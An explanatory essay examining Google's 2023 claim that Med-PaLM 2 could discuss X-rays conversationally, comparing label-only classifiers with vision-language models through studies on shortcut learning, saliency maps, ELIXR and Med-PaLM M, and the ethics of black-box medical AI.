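# Med-PaLM 2 and conversational reading of medical images, compared with classifiers that output only a label

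## What Google showed in 2023 and the claim it raised

Med-PaLM 2 is a large language model (a program that replies to text with text) that Google adapted for medicine and announced in March 2023. It first drew attention for its scores on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. At its I/O developer conference on 10 May 2023, Google said it was "working to add" the ability to synthesize information from plain films (ordinary X-rays) and mammograms (breast X-rays), and asked its audience to imagine "an AI collaborator" that would help radiologists interpret images and communicate the results (Google, 2023).

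MedTech Dive, a medical device trade publication, reported that Med-PaLM 2 would review X-rays and mammograms, write reports on them and respond to follow-up questions. Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google, told the health news outlet STAT that this had not been an option until that year. Now you could give a system an image, and "it writes a report and then you can ask it follow-up questions." For Google's example, an X-ray of a broken wrist, the model produced a three-point summary and an "impression" of an acute distal radius fracture, a fresh break at the wrist end of the forearm bone on the thumb side. MedTech Dive's account of the example includes no follow-up question, so the claim that users could question the model about an image rested on Corrado's description.

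MedTech Dive singled out the model's conversational ability as new. Existing systems, it wrote, "review images and deliver conclusions without explaining their reasoning". With Google's model, a doctor could in theory discuss an image as with a colleague, "turning a black box into an ongoing dialogue". The article cautioned that Google had yet to show the model working in healthcare settings, and that IBM's Watson Health had already failed to live up to similar expectations. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Google's paper on the first Med-PaLM, had drawn much the same contrast, describing medical AI models as mostly single-task systems "lacking expressivity and interactive capabilities".

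### What a radiologist writes, and how to score a reading

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images. To read a wrist X-ray, a radiologist follows the outline of each bone, checks the joints and soft tissue, compares the image with any earlier ones, and interprets what it shows in light of why the patient came in. The written report has two main parts, the findings and the impression. The findings describe what the image shows, for instance a dark line across the end of the radius with the broken piece tilted backward. The impression gives the conclusion, here a fracture, and often advises what to do next. Google's example followed this form. The findings are evidence for the impression, so another doctor can look for the line in the image and disagree.

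Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a reader, human or machine, interprets medical images. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader clears.

- sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Suppose a reader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity looks at 1,000 wrist X-rays, of which 200 show a fracture. The reader finds 180 fractures, misses 20, and raises 40 false alarms among the 800 unbroken wrists, so 82% of the 220 alarms are right. Now suppose a reader with the same sensitivity and specificity screens 1,000 women for breast cancer, and ten of them have it. The reader finds nine cancers and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of the alarms are right. An alarm alone gives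 a clinician little help in telling the real cancers from the false alarms, but the reasons for it might help.

### Labels, sentences and where each comes from

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program gives the network many examples, and after each one it compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule for what a fracture looks like or can read one off the weights afterwards, which is why neural networks are called "black boxes".

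MedTech Dive's contrast presents label-only classifiers as the weaker systems. These classifiers map an image to a fixed list of findings, each with a score or a yes/no, and give no reasons in words. Corrado and Matias (2023), in *Multimodal medical AI*, describe the typical output of specialised medical AI as structured, such as a grade or a mask that marks regions of the image.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. It splits the text into tokens, fragments of about four characters each, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Google Cloud's *MedLM API*, the technical documentation for a product based on Med-PaLM 2, describes a setting called temperature that controls this choice. At zero the model always picks the most probable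 token, and higher values allow less probable ones. The model produces both a diagnosis and its explanation this way, with no separate step that looks up why it reached the diagnosis.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It converts the image into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the words. In *Google's Multimodal Med-PaLM with Vivek Natarajan and Tao Tu*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Google researchers, Natarajan said that a language model can state in a sentence the classification that a classifier gives as a row of probabilities. A conversational system, as Corrado meant it, is a vision-language model that describes a medical image and then answers a clinician's follow-up questions about it.

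### Three things that go by similar names

The version of Med-PaLM 2 that Google published takes only text, not images. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) started from PaLM 2, Google's general-purpose language model, and trained it further on five sets of medical questions and answers. Their best result was 86.5% on MedQA, a test of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, up from 67.2% for the first Med-PaLM. In the journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) attribute the 86.5% to a variant tuned only on MedQA and report 85.4% for the main model.

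The team also asked physicians to compare written answers to 1,066 health questions from consumers. The physicians preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine measures, but rated the model worse on inaccurate or irrelevant content. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the model's answers had a median length of 794 characters, compared with 337.5 for physicians' answers. In a pilot with questions that had come up during actual care, specialists preferred the model's answers to those of generalist doctors 65% of the time, but specialists and generalists alike preferred a specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. These results concern medical knowledge in text and do not show whether a model can find a fracture in an X-ray. Doctors can favour an answer on most measures while marking it down for inaccurate or irrelevant content, and that combination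 would be a problem in a radiology report.

The image-reading extension of May 2023 is much less well documented. Becker's Hospital Review traced the news to a Google video of 10 May and noted that the model was not publicly available. Two weeks later, Manyika and Dean (2023) wrote in *Google Research at I/O 2023* only that Google was "exploring" inputs such as X-rays. Neither version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper reports sensitivity or specificity for reading images. The wrist X-ray example shows what a report from such a system could look like, but it came without an error rate.

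Google presented Med-PaLM M, a true vision-language model, in the summer of 2023. The Decoder's *Med-PaLM M is Google Deepmind's all-purpose AI medical expert* states that the model is not a multimodal version of Med-PaLM 2. Google built it by further training PaLM-E, a model it had designed for robots, on medical data. Tao Tu told The Cognitive Revolution that the developers used no weights from earlier specialised models.

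Google's own presentation makes it easy to confuse Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM M. Google Research's *Med-PaLM*, the project home page, introduces Med-PaLM M under a heading about extending Med-PaLM 2 beyond language, next to an image demonstration captioned "Example only". Futurum Group's *Google Research Introduces Med-PaLM 2 To Improve Health Outcomes* credits Med-PaLM 2 with chest X-ray results that belong to Med-PaLM M. The 86.5% and those X-ray results come from two different models, so it is wrong to cite them as achievements of a single system.

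### What became of Med-PaLM 2

Google tested the model on text. In April 2023, Gupta and Waldron (2023) announced in *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare* that selected Google Cloud customers would begin limited testing and might use it to answer medical questions and summarise documents. According to Healthcare Dive, the testers included the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, the Mayo Clinic and the records vendor Meditech. That July, Fortune (2023) repeated Corrado's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that he did not feel the technology was ready for his own family's care. When Google widened the preview in September, Gupta and Corrado (2023) described uses in *How 3 healthcare organizations are using generative AI* that did not involve reading images, namely drafting clinical notes, searching patient records and handling the paperwork of drug trials.

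On 13 December 2023 Google released MedLM, a pair of models based on Med-PaLM 2. Both accepted only text, so they could not read a mammogram or any other medical image. Google Cloud's *MedLM model card* also ruled out "any diagnostic or therapeutic purpose" and any use as a medical device. It gave several examples of forbidden uses, including analyzing a radiologist's written report on a patient's mammogram to list follow-up actions.

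MedLM lasted less than two years as a product. On 14 May 2025, Google announced in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* that MedLM was deprecated and would be unavailable from 29 September 2025. Google named no successor in the notice, though it had by then moved its medical work to newer models. Corrado and Barral (2024), in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, had introduced a family of medical models, based on Gemini, that handle images as well as text. Six days after the notice, Google added MedGemma, a collection of open models for developers, to its catalogue. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, announced further versions that July, including a large one that takes both images and text.

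### The claim and its four premises

The contrast MedTech Dive drew has stayed relevant longer than the product that prompted it because it applies to any conversational system. The claim is that clinicians will find a system easier to trust, oversee and correct if they can question it about an image than if it returns only a label.

A model's stated reasons are the text it gives in support of its conclusion, regardless of what actually produced that conclusion. They are correct if they are true of the patient, plausible if they convince a reader, and faithful if they describe what produced the model's answer. Reasons can be correct and plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model answers "fracture" and explains that a dark line crosses the end of the radius. The line is there, so the reason is correct, and a doctor will find it plausible. But if the answer actually depended on a plaster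 cast at the edge of the image, the reason is unfaithful, and the model may diagnose a fracture in the next patient with a cast, with an equally fluent explanation, whether or not the bone is broken.

For the claim to hold, roughly four things have to be true:

1. **The stated reasons come from the image.** They have to be grounded, meaning that the answer changes when the relevant part of the image changes. A model trained on thousands of fracture reports can write a likely description of a fracture with no fracture in front of it. A doctor who questions such a model is testing its command of report prose.
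2. **Clinicians can tell good reasons from bad.** Even a grounded model will make mistakes. Its reasons help only if readers reject the wrong ones and accept the right ones. Readers can fail through over-reliance, which is following advice that is wrong, or through under-reliance, which is rejecting advice that is right. A well-written reason could make over-reliance worse.
3. **Being able to ask questions adds something.** A written report with findings already gives reasons, and it might deliver the whole benefit without any dialogue. The follow-up answer comes from the same model as the original error. It may expose the error, defend it, or give way to a doctor who is mistaken.
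4. **The gain survives in real care.** In an experiment, clinicians look at chosen images under controlled conditions. In a hospital they are busy, most screening images show no disease, and each question to the system takes time from the next patient.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If the first fails only in part, so that the reasons are correct but unfaithful, a description can still point a doctor to the right spot on the X-ray, where the doctor can check it. If the second fails, the explanation may do harm by persuading a doctor to trust a wrong reading that they might have doubted if given only a label.

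Comparing the systems only by whether they explain their findings leaves out accuracy. If, in the earlier example of 200 fractures, a label-only classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a conversational system 80%, the classifier would miss 20 fractures and the conversational system 40. The conversational system's explanations would have to help doctors find 20 of the fractures it missed just to match the classifier.

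## What a label-only classifier tells a clinician, and what it hides

### From pixels to a flag

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A label-only classifier turns that grid into a yes or no for each finding on its list. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) built a fairly typical one from DenseNet-121, a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to pick up patterns. They trained it on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using labels for 14 findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports.

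The classifier works in four steps:

1. **Pixels.** The software shrinks the X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels.
2. **Features.** Layer after layer of filters turns the pixels into features, which are numbers that measure how strongly some pattern is present. The last layer produces a 10-by-10 grid laid over the image, with 1,024 feature values in each cell.
3. **Scores.** The network averages each feature over the grid, multiplies the average by a weight and adds up the results, with a different set of weights for each finding. A formula then squeezes each total into a score between 0 and 1.
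4. **Flags.** The software compares each score with a threshold and flags the finding if the score is higher.

Training sets the weights, but people choose the threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This network averaged 0.847 on NIH images it had not trained on.

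### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity processes 1,000 X-rays, and 2% of the patients have the finding.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No flag | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags are right, about 16%. A flag therefore raises the estimated chance of disease from 2% to about 16%, which is a good reason to look again but not to start treatment. With no flag, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The clinician can't tell from a flag whether this patient is one of the 18 correct cases or the 98 false alarms, where on the image the problem is, or what raised the score. A missing flag also gives no information about diseases that aren't on the classifier's list.

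Even these modest inferences depend on numbers that hold at the clinician's own hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images carried a pneumonia label. For each hospital they set the threshold so that the classifier caught at least 95% of cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of its flags were correct. On X-rays from an Indiana network, where 1% of patients had pneumonia, only about 1% of its flags were correct. Specificity also fell, from 43% to 9%, but the rarity of the disease explains most of the drop in correct flags. Even if specificity had stayed at 43%, fewer than 2% of the Indiana flags would have been correct.

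Thresholds can fail in ways that are harder to notice. When Chapagai and colleagues applied thresholds tuned on NIH images to X-rays from Stanford, sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) dropped from 42% to under 1%. The network still ranked patients well, with an AUROC for edema above 0.82, but nearly all the scores fell below the cut-off, so clinicians there would have seen almost no flags.

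Seeing the score helps somewhat. In X-rays from two Hanoi hospitals, 57% of the network's flags were false, and keeping only the higher-scoring half lowered that to 42%. But a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease only if the classifier is calibrated, so that 80% of X-rays with that score show the disease. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers on top of the image-processing part of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. All three were miscalibrated to some degree, despite AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.91.

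### Shortcut learning

Training rewards a classifier for separating positive from negative images, whatever cues it uses. Shortcut learning happens when the classifier relies on a cue that is correlated with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. The *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives a simple example. If all the diseased patients were scanned on one manufacturer's machine and all the healthy ones on another's, a model could get a perfect training score by telling the scanners apart. On new patients split evenly between the scanners, it would do no better than chance.

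Zech and colleagues found something close to this in real hospital data. They trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images. Pneumonia labels were so much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. A pneumonia classifier trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

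To check whether the hospital cue was responsible, the team built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the classifier scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With almost all the cases from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut made the classifier look much better in the usual kind of test but, if anything, made it worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

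One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing it wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time. The team worked out why only after going through images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one kind stored its images with the colours inverted.

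Treatment can also leave a cue in the image. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to drain it. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The classifier was therefore less accurate for patients without a drain, who need it more because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

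During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks with the same kind of data, in which the positive images came from publications and websites and the negative ones from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The team then swapped the left/right markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. They also warn that testing at another hospital won't catch every shortcut, since some cues, such as patient positioning, recur across hospitals.

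Classifiers can use cues that a radiologist wouldn't notice at all. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, 2020) reports that networks could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96, and age with an AUROC above 0.90. When the training data was skewed toward older patients, a classifier used age as a shortcut for heart failure. That classifier scored 0.66 on a population without the skew, and changing the training method raised the score to 0.84. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes Alzheimer's classifiers that exploited sex and race in brain scans, although the scans had no visible cue to either.

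The output "Pneumothorax, 0.92" looks the same whether the score came from air around the lung or from the chest drain used to treat it. A doctor who checks the image can catch a false positive, but a correct label doesn't reveal that the classifier relied on the drain and might miss a pneumothorax in a patient without one.

Shortcuts also occur in models other than label-only classifiers. Pedersen and colleagues found signs of them in MedCLIP's image encoder, although the gap between images with and without drains was much smaller there (0.840 against 0.812).

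### Scores, boxes and saliency maps

Many existing products show a score, draw a box around the suspected finding, or overlay a saliency map, which colours the regions that most affected the output. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reported that clinical practices were already using such maps for quality assurance with chest X-ray tools. MedTech Dive's claim that existing systems "deliver conclusions without explaining their reasoning" is therefore too broad, though it is accurate about explanations in words.

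Boxes and saliency maps look alike on a screen but mean different things. A network that draws boxes has usually trained on boxes drawn by radiologists, so its box marks where it predicts disease and should be judged by whether the disease is there. A saliency map comes from a classifier trained only on labels. It is supposed to show which regions raised the classifier's score, and should be judged by whether those regions actually did.

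Grad-CAM is probably the best-known way to compute a saliency map, and for a network like the one Chapagai and colleagues built the arithmetic is short. Write A<sub>k</sub>(u,v) for the value of feature k in grid cell (u,v), and w<sub>k</sub> for the weight that links feature k to, say, pneumothorax. The cell's contribution is then

M(u,v) = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> A<sub>k</sub>(u,v)

and the score, before the squeezing formula, is the average of M over all the cells plus a constant. Grad-CAM sets negative contributions to zero, stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it. If a tiny grid had four cells that contributed 6, 1, 1 and 0, the average would be 2 and the bright patch would sit on the cell with the 6. Networks built differently need an extra step, in which the software calculates how much the score would shift if each feature changed slightly.

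Each cell of the map covers a block of about 32 by 32 pixels, so the map is blurry. The map is also the score spread out over the image, so it can't be used as an independent check on that score.

### Whether the maps work

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps correctly mark the location of disease. It compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, counting a hit when a map's brightest point fell inside the outline other radiologists had drawn. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate was still 29% below the radiologists' on average and 66% below for lung lesions, which tend to be small. Grad-CAM did better on a measure of overlap, beating the radiologists on two of the ten findings.

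*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight saliency methods with an average of radiologists' outlines of pneumothorax, used as the same mask for every patient. Only one method located pneumothorax significantly better than this mask, and a network trained to outline pneumothorax did better than all eight.

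If a saliency map highlights a chest drain instead of the pneumothorax, the mapping method may be poor, or the classifier may really have relied on the drain. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

A more basic requirement is that the map depend on the classifier. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, but Guided Backpropagation's hardly did, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. Such a map can look convincing on an X-ray because it follows the anatomy.

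Arun and colleagues repeated this test on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM passed, but XRAI, which had located disease best, failed. The team also checked whether two separately trained copies of a network gave similar maps, and all eight methods failed at least one of the team's tests.

Passing the random-weights test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful. A stricter test hides the regions a map ranks highest and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a breast MRI classifier and found that the result depends on how the regions are hidden. They scored each run by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they removed patches from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random ranking scored 0.512. When they painted the patches black, the scores were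 0.347 and 0.355, so Grad-CAM looked barely better than chance. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and it is unclear whether the rankings would hold for a more accurate one.

Clinicians most need a map to show when a particular flag is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether correct flags scored higher than wrong ones. On NIH images, the measure did no better than guessing (0.484, where 0.5 is chance), while the classifier's confidence scored 0.646. Adding the map measure to the confidence score never improved error detection by more than 0.011 at any of the three sites. In Hanoi, it made detection worse for the convolutional network because the relation between concentrated maps and correct flags was the reverse of that at the training hospital.

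Their explanation is that features inside the chest can raise the score strongly even when the disease is absent, so the heat map for a confident false alarm concentrates on the chest as much as the map for a true case. Their measure is crude because it doesn't distinguish a map on the correct part of the lung from one on the wrong part, and they didn't test radiologists with the maps. Still, a heat map over the lungs is weak evidence that the classifier's flag is correct.

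Saliency maps have been more useful to developers than to clinicians. DeGrave and colleagues noticed the left/right markers partly because the maps kept highlighting them, then swapped the markers to confirm that the classifier was relying on them. They could look for a pattern across many maps and test it experimentally, which a radiologist with one patient and one map cannot do.

### Is a good track record enough?

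Suppose a hospital has a classifier with good test results and no explanation that anyone can rely on. May its doctors use it? The ethicist Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that they may, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view. The shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors already use treatments whose workings nobody understands.
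2. What justifies using them is evidence that they work.
3. A classifier can have evidence of that kind.
4. So doctors can be justified in relying on a classifier that nobody can explain.

The first premise is hard to dispute. London gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

I think the third premise is where the analogy is weakest.

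Aspirin acts much the same on patients in Indiana and New York, but the pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues trained did not carry over as consistently. The evidence for a classifier therefore has to come from the hospital that will use it, and the hospital has to renew that evidence from time to time. This doesn't refute the premise, and trials in screening programmes supply some evidence of this kind.

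Durán and Jongsma argue that a result deserves belief if the process behind it reliably produces correct results, an account they call computational reliabilism. The account originally applied to computer simulations, and they accept that black-box algorithms still need their own reliability indicators.

The second premise has a problem when applied to a single patient. A classifier can be as reliable as its makers promise and still be wrong about 84% of the people it flags, as in the example of 1,000 X-rays. Its record there justifies believing that a flagged patient has a 16% chance of disease. Whether that justifies a biopsy depends on the harm of the biopsy, the harm of waiting and what the patient wants. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.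 Durán and Jongsma largely concede the point. They had already held in their original paper that such knowledge can't justify action alone, and in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) they treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and two colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods can't adequately explain a classifier's label for an individual patient. A heat map marks a region of the image but doesn't show what in the region mattered, so doctors have to guess, and they naturally guess whatever they would have looked for anyway. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, which makes their position closer to London's than the usual division into two camps suggests. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with Ghassemi among its many authors, also calls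 for experts to check a system's predictions against real outcomes instead of explaining them afterwards.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful without replicating what the model did. It argues that even an approximation can improve a clinician's working understanding of a system, make the clinician and system more accurate together, and help the clinician justify a decision. These benefits need to be tested, and the error-detection results for saliency maps are discouraging.

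Another objection concerns informed consent. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that someone who gets only an unexplained output can just decide whether to rely on it, which falls short of an informed choice. If the doctor is in that position, so is the patient who has to consent to treatment. One reply, following London, is that much medical decision-making is already opaque. A more practical reply is that doctors can often give the reasons themselves. If a classifier flags a wrist X-ray, a radiologist can look again and point to the broken bone. This works only if a human reads the image and can see the finding.

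Unexplained outputs may also go unused. Joshua Hatherley and co-authors defend interpretability partly by arguing that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. Hildt describes a trial in Copenhagen in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more than those who didn't. The lack of explanations may be the reason, but nobody studied why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts, and the software also raised relatively many false alarms.

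How much an explanation matters seems to depend on who acts on the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. For a classifier that prompts a radiologist to look again, local evidence of accuracy matters most, and a saliency map adds little. Explanations in words might add more, since a clinician can check a sentence such as "the lung edge is visible here" against the image. Chapagai and colleagues propose judging these explanations by the same standard as saliency maps, which is whether they reveal errors at a new hospital better than the model's confidence does.

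## How a language model comes to discuss an image

### From an image to vectors

The lists of numbers that a language model makes from its tokens are called vectors. To discuss an image, it needs the image in the same form. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, give the numbers for a model that the chipmaker NVIDIA built to read CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. The conversion goes like this:

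1. The software resamples the chest or abdomen to a cube of 192 × 192 × 192 points and cuts it into blocks of 8 × 8 × 8. That makes 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 blocks.
2. An image encoder, a neural network for images, turns each block into a vector of 864 features.
3. A small network called a projector converts each of these into a vector of 2,560 numbers, the length this language model uses for a token of text.
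4. The software puts the image vectors into one sequence with the vectors for the clinician's question, and attaches to each one its position in the scan.

The chest X-ray classifier that Chapagai and colleagues built works in much the same way as far as step 2. It then averages its features and computes 14 scores, whereas a vision-language model passes the features to a language model.

The language model receives vectors that an encoder produces from the image, not the image itself. If the encoder misses a hairline fracture, the vectors won't include it, and follow-up questions can't recover it. Some designs also discard detail to save computation. According to Myronenko and colleagues, MedGemma 1.5, a later version of Google's open medical model, takes in a CT scan as a sample of flat slices, so a small lesion that falls between two of them is lost.

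### One token at a time

The model writes its answer with a mechanism called attention. For each new token, it gives a weight to every earlier vector in the sequence, image and text alike, and mixes the vectors in those proportions. The result determines the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | image, question) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

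Every token can depend on both the image and all the text before it. Suppose the model has written "There is a small right-sided". The image vectors may favour "pneumothorax", but the model has also learned which words usually come next in a report. Many of these models train on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Massachusetts hospital. *ELIXR* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 24% of MIMIC-CXR images show a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and under 5% a pneumothorax. A model that ignored the image would therefore usually do better to write "pleural effusion".

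Training on reports pushes the model to use the image only as far as that helps it predict the text. For each token in the radiologist's real report, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The formula has no term for medical importance, so an error about which lung is affected gets the same penalty as an equally improbable choice between "seen" and "noted".

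If the model writes "fracture" before its reasons, those reasons cannot have produced the conclusion, and the model computes them partly from the word "fracture". If it writes the reasons first, the conclusion may depend on them. But the image vectors are still in the sequence, so the model can also reach its conclusion directly from the image, without relying on the reasons.

### A language model that calls an image tool

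Corrado and Matias described three ways to give a medical language model access to images. In the simplest, which they call tool use, the language model sends the X-ray to a separate radiology system and includes the response in its answer. One benefit they list is that the two systems communicate in a form people can read, which makes errors easier to trace. However, little information passes between them.

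With this design, the language model's explanation can be only as specific as the tool's message. If the tool returns "pneumothorax, 0.92", the model can explain what a pneumothorax is and why it is dangerous, but it would have to invent any detail about where the lung edge lies in this patient. However, a hospital can store the message and later check exactly what the conclusion was based on, which neither of the other designs allows.

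Some newer systems build the same separation into a single product. Myronenko and colleagues describe CT-AGRG, in which a classifier first picks the abnormalities from a list of 18 and a text generator then writes one sentence about each. The sentences read like observations that led to a diagnosis, but the classifier made the diagnosis before they were written.

### ELIXR, an encoder grafted onto PaLM 2

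The second design joins an image encoder directly to a language model. Google's ELIXR did this with PaLM 2, the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues first trained the encoder to match X-rays with their reports, so that the vector for an X-ray was closer to the vector for its own report than to those for other reports. They then kept the encoder and PaLM 2 fixed and trained only an adapter between them.

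The encoder divides an X-ray of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels into a 40-by-40 grid, which the software averages down to 8 by 8, so that each cell covers a square of about 160 pixels a side. The adapter compresses these cells into 32 vectors, which are all that PaLM 2 receives of the image. Training adjusted the adapter until PaLM 2 could write the report's impression, or conclusion, from these vectors. The adapter therefore learned to pass on the information needed for the impression, which may be less than a clinician wants to ask about.

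ELIXR's best-known figures are for classification. On a Stanford test set, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.850 across 13 findings without any training on labels for that task. On the five main findings, it reached 0.893 with about 2,200 labelled training images and 0.898 with about 22,000. These are the scores of a label-only classifier, and PaLM 2 had no part in them. For the first figure, the software scored whether the image's vector was closer to the vector of a phrase such as "apical pneumothorax" or to that of "no pneumothorax". For the other two, the team trained a small classifier on the encoder's output.

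The part that answered questions did much worse. It got 58.7% right on a public set of 574 questions. On questions about 48 hospital cases it got 54.8%, and the result depended on what the question was about:

| Question about | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whether a finding is present | 64.5% |
| Where it is | 41.0% |
| Its size, severity or type | 25.0% |

The last two rows are the questions a clinician would most naturally ask a system that had just reported a finding. The cases came from intensive care and were harder than most, but that does not explain why identifying where a finding was proved so much harder than identifying whether it was present.

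The team's prompts also made it unclear where an answer came from. Neither stage of ELIXR had learned to follow instructions, so the software first generated a draft impression and inserted it before each question. It then prompted PaLM 2 to answer from the X-ray, "the findings, and/or your medical knowledge". A reply about a pneumothorax could come from the 32 vectors, the draft or general knowledge, and a reader cannot tell which from the reply. If the draft was wrong, the answer to a follow-up question could repeat the mistake.

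Med-PaLM 2 also had a small role in checking X-ray reports for errors. Xu and colleagues planted errors in some reports and had ELIXR answer a dozen questions about each X-ray. Med-PaLM 2, which received only text, then compared the answers with the report. Together, the two models correctly judged 60.4% of 48 cases according to the paper's tables, though its abstract gives 62.5%. They accepted as correct only 53% of the 15 reports without a planted error.

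The parts of a grafted system can be tested separately, which makes it easier to find the cause of a mistake. If the encoder ranks an X-ray correctly for pneumothorax but the written answer is wrong, the fault lies in the adapter or the language model. Such testing helps developers more than users, because no clinician can read the 32 vectors.

### Med-PaLM M, one model for every task

In the third design, Google trained all the weights together. In *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023) further trained PaLM-E on 14 medical tasks with over a million examples, from exam questions to mammograms and skin photographs. The result was Med-PaLM M, in versions of 12, 84 and 562 billion weights. They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which is a low resolution for radiology.

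The same weights produce both the label and the sentences about it, but the training did not require the two to agree. The model learned classification as multiple-choice questions that called for a bare answer, and it learned to write reports as a separate task. Accurate classification did not guarantee a coherent description in a test on 138 chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which the model had not been trained to detect. The smallest version classified 87.0% of the images correctly, and the largest 87.7%. But when the team asked for an explanation along with the yes or no, the smallest version failed to describe the image coherently. The larger ones found the main lesion and located it correctly, though one of them added that the left lung appeared clear when it contained a second, smaller lesion.

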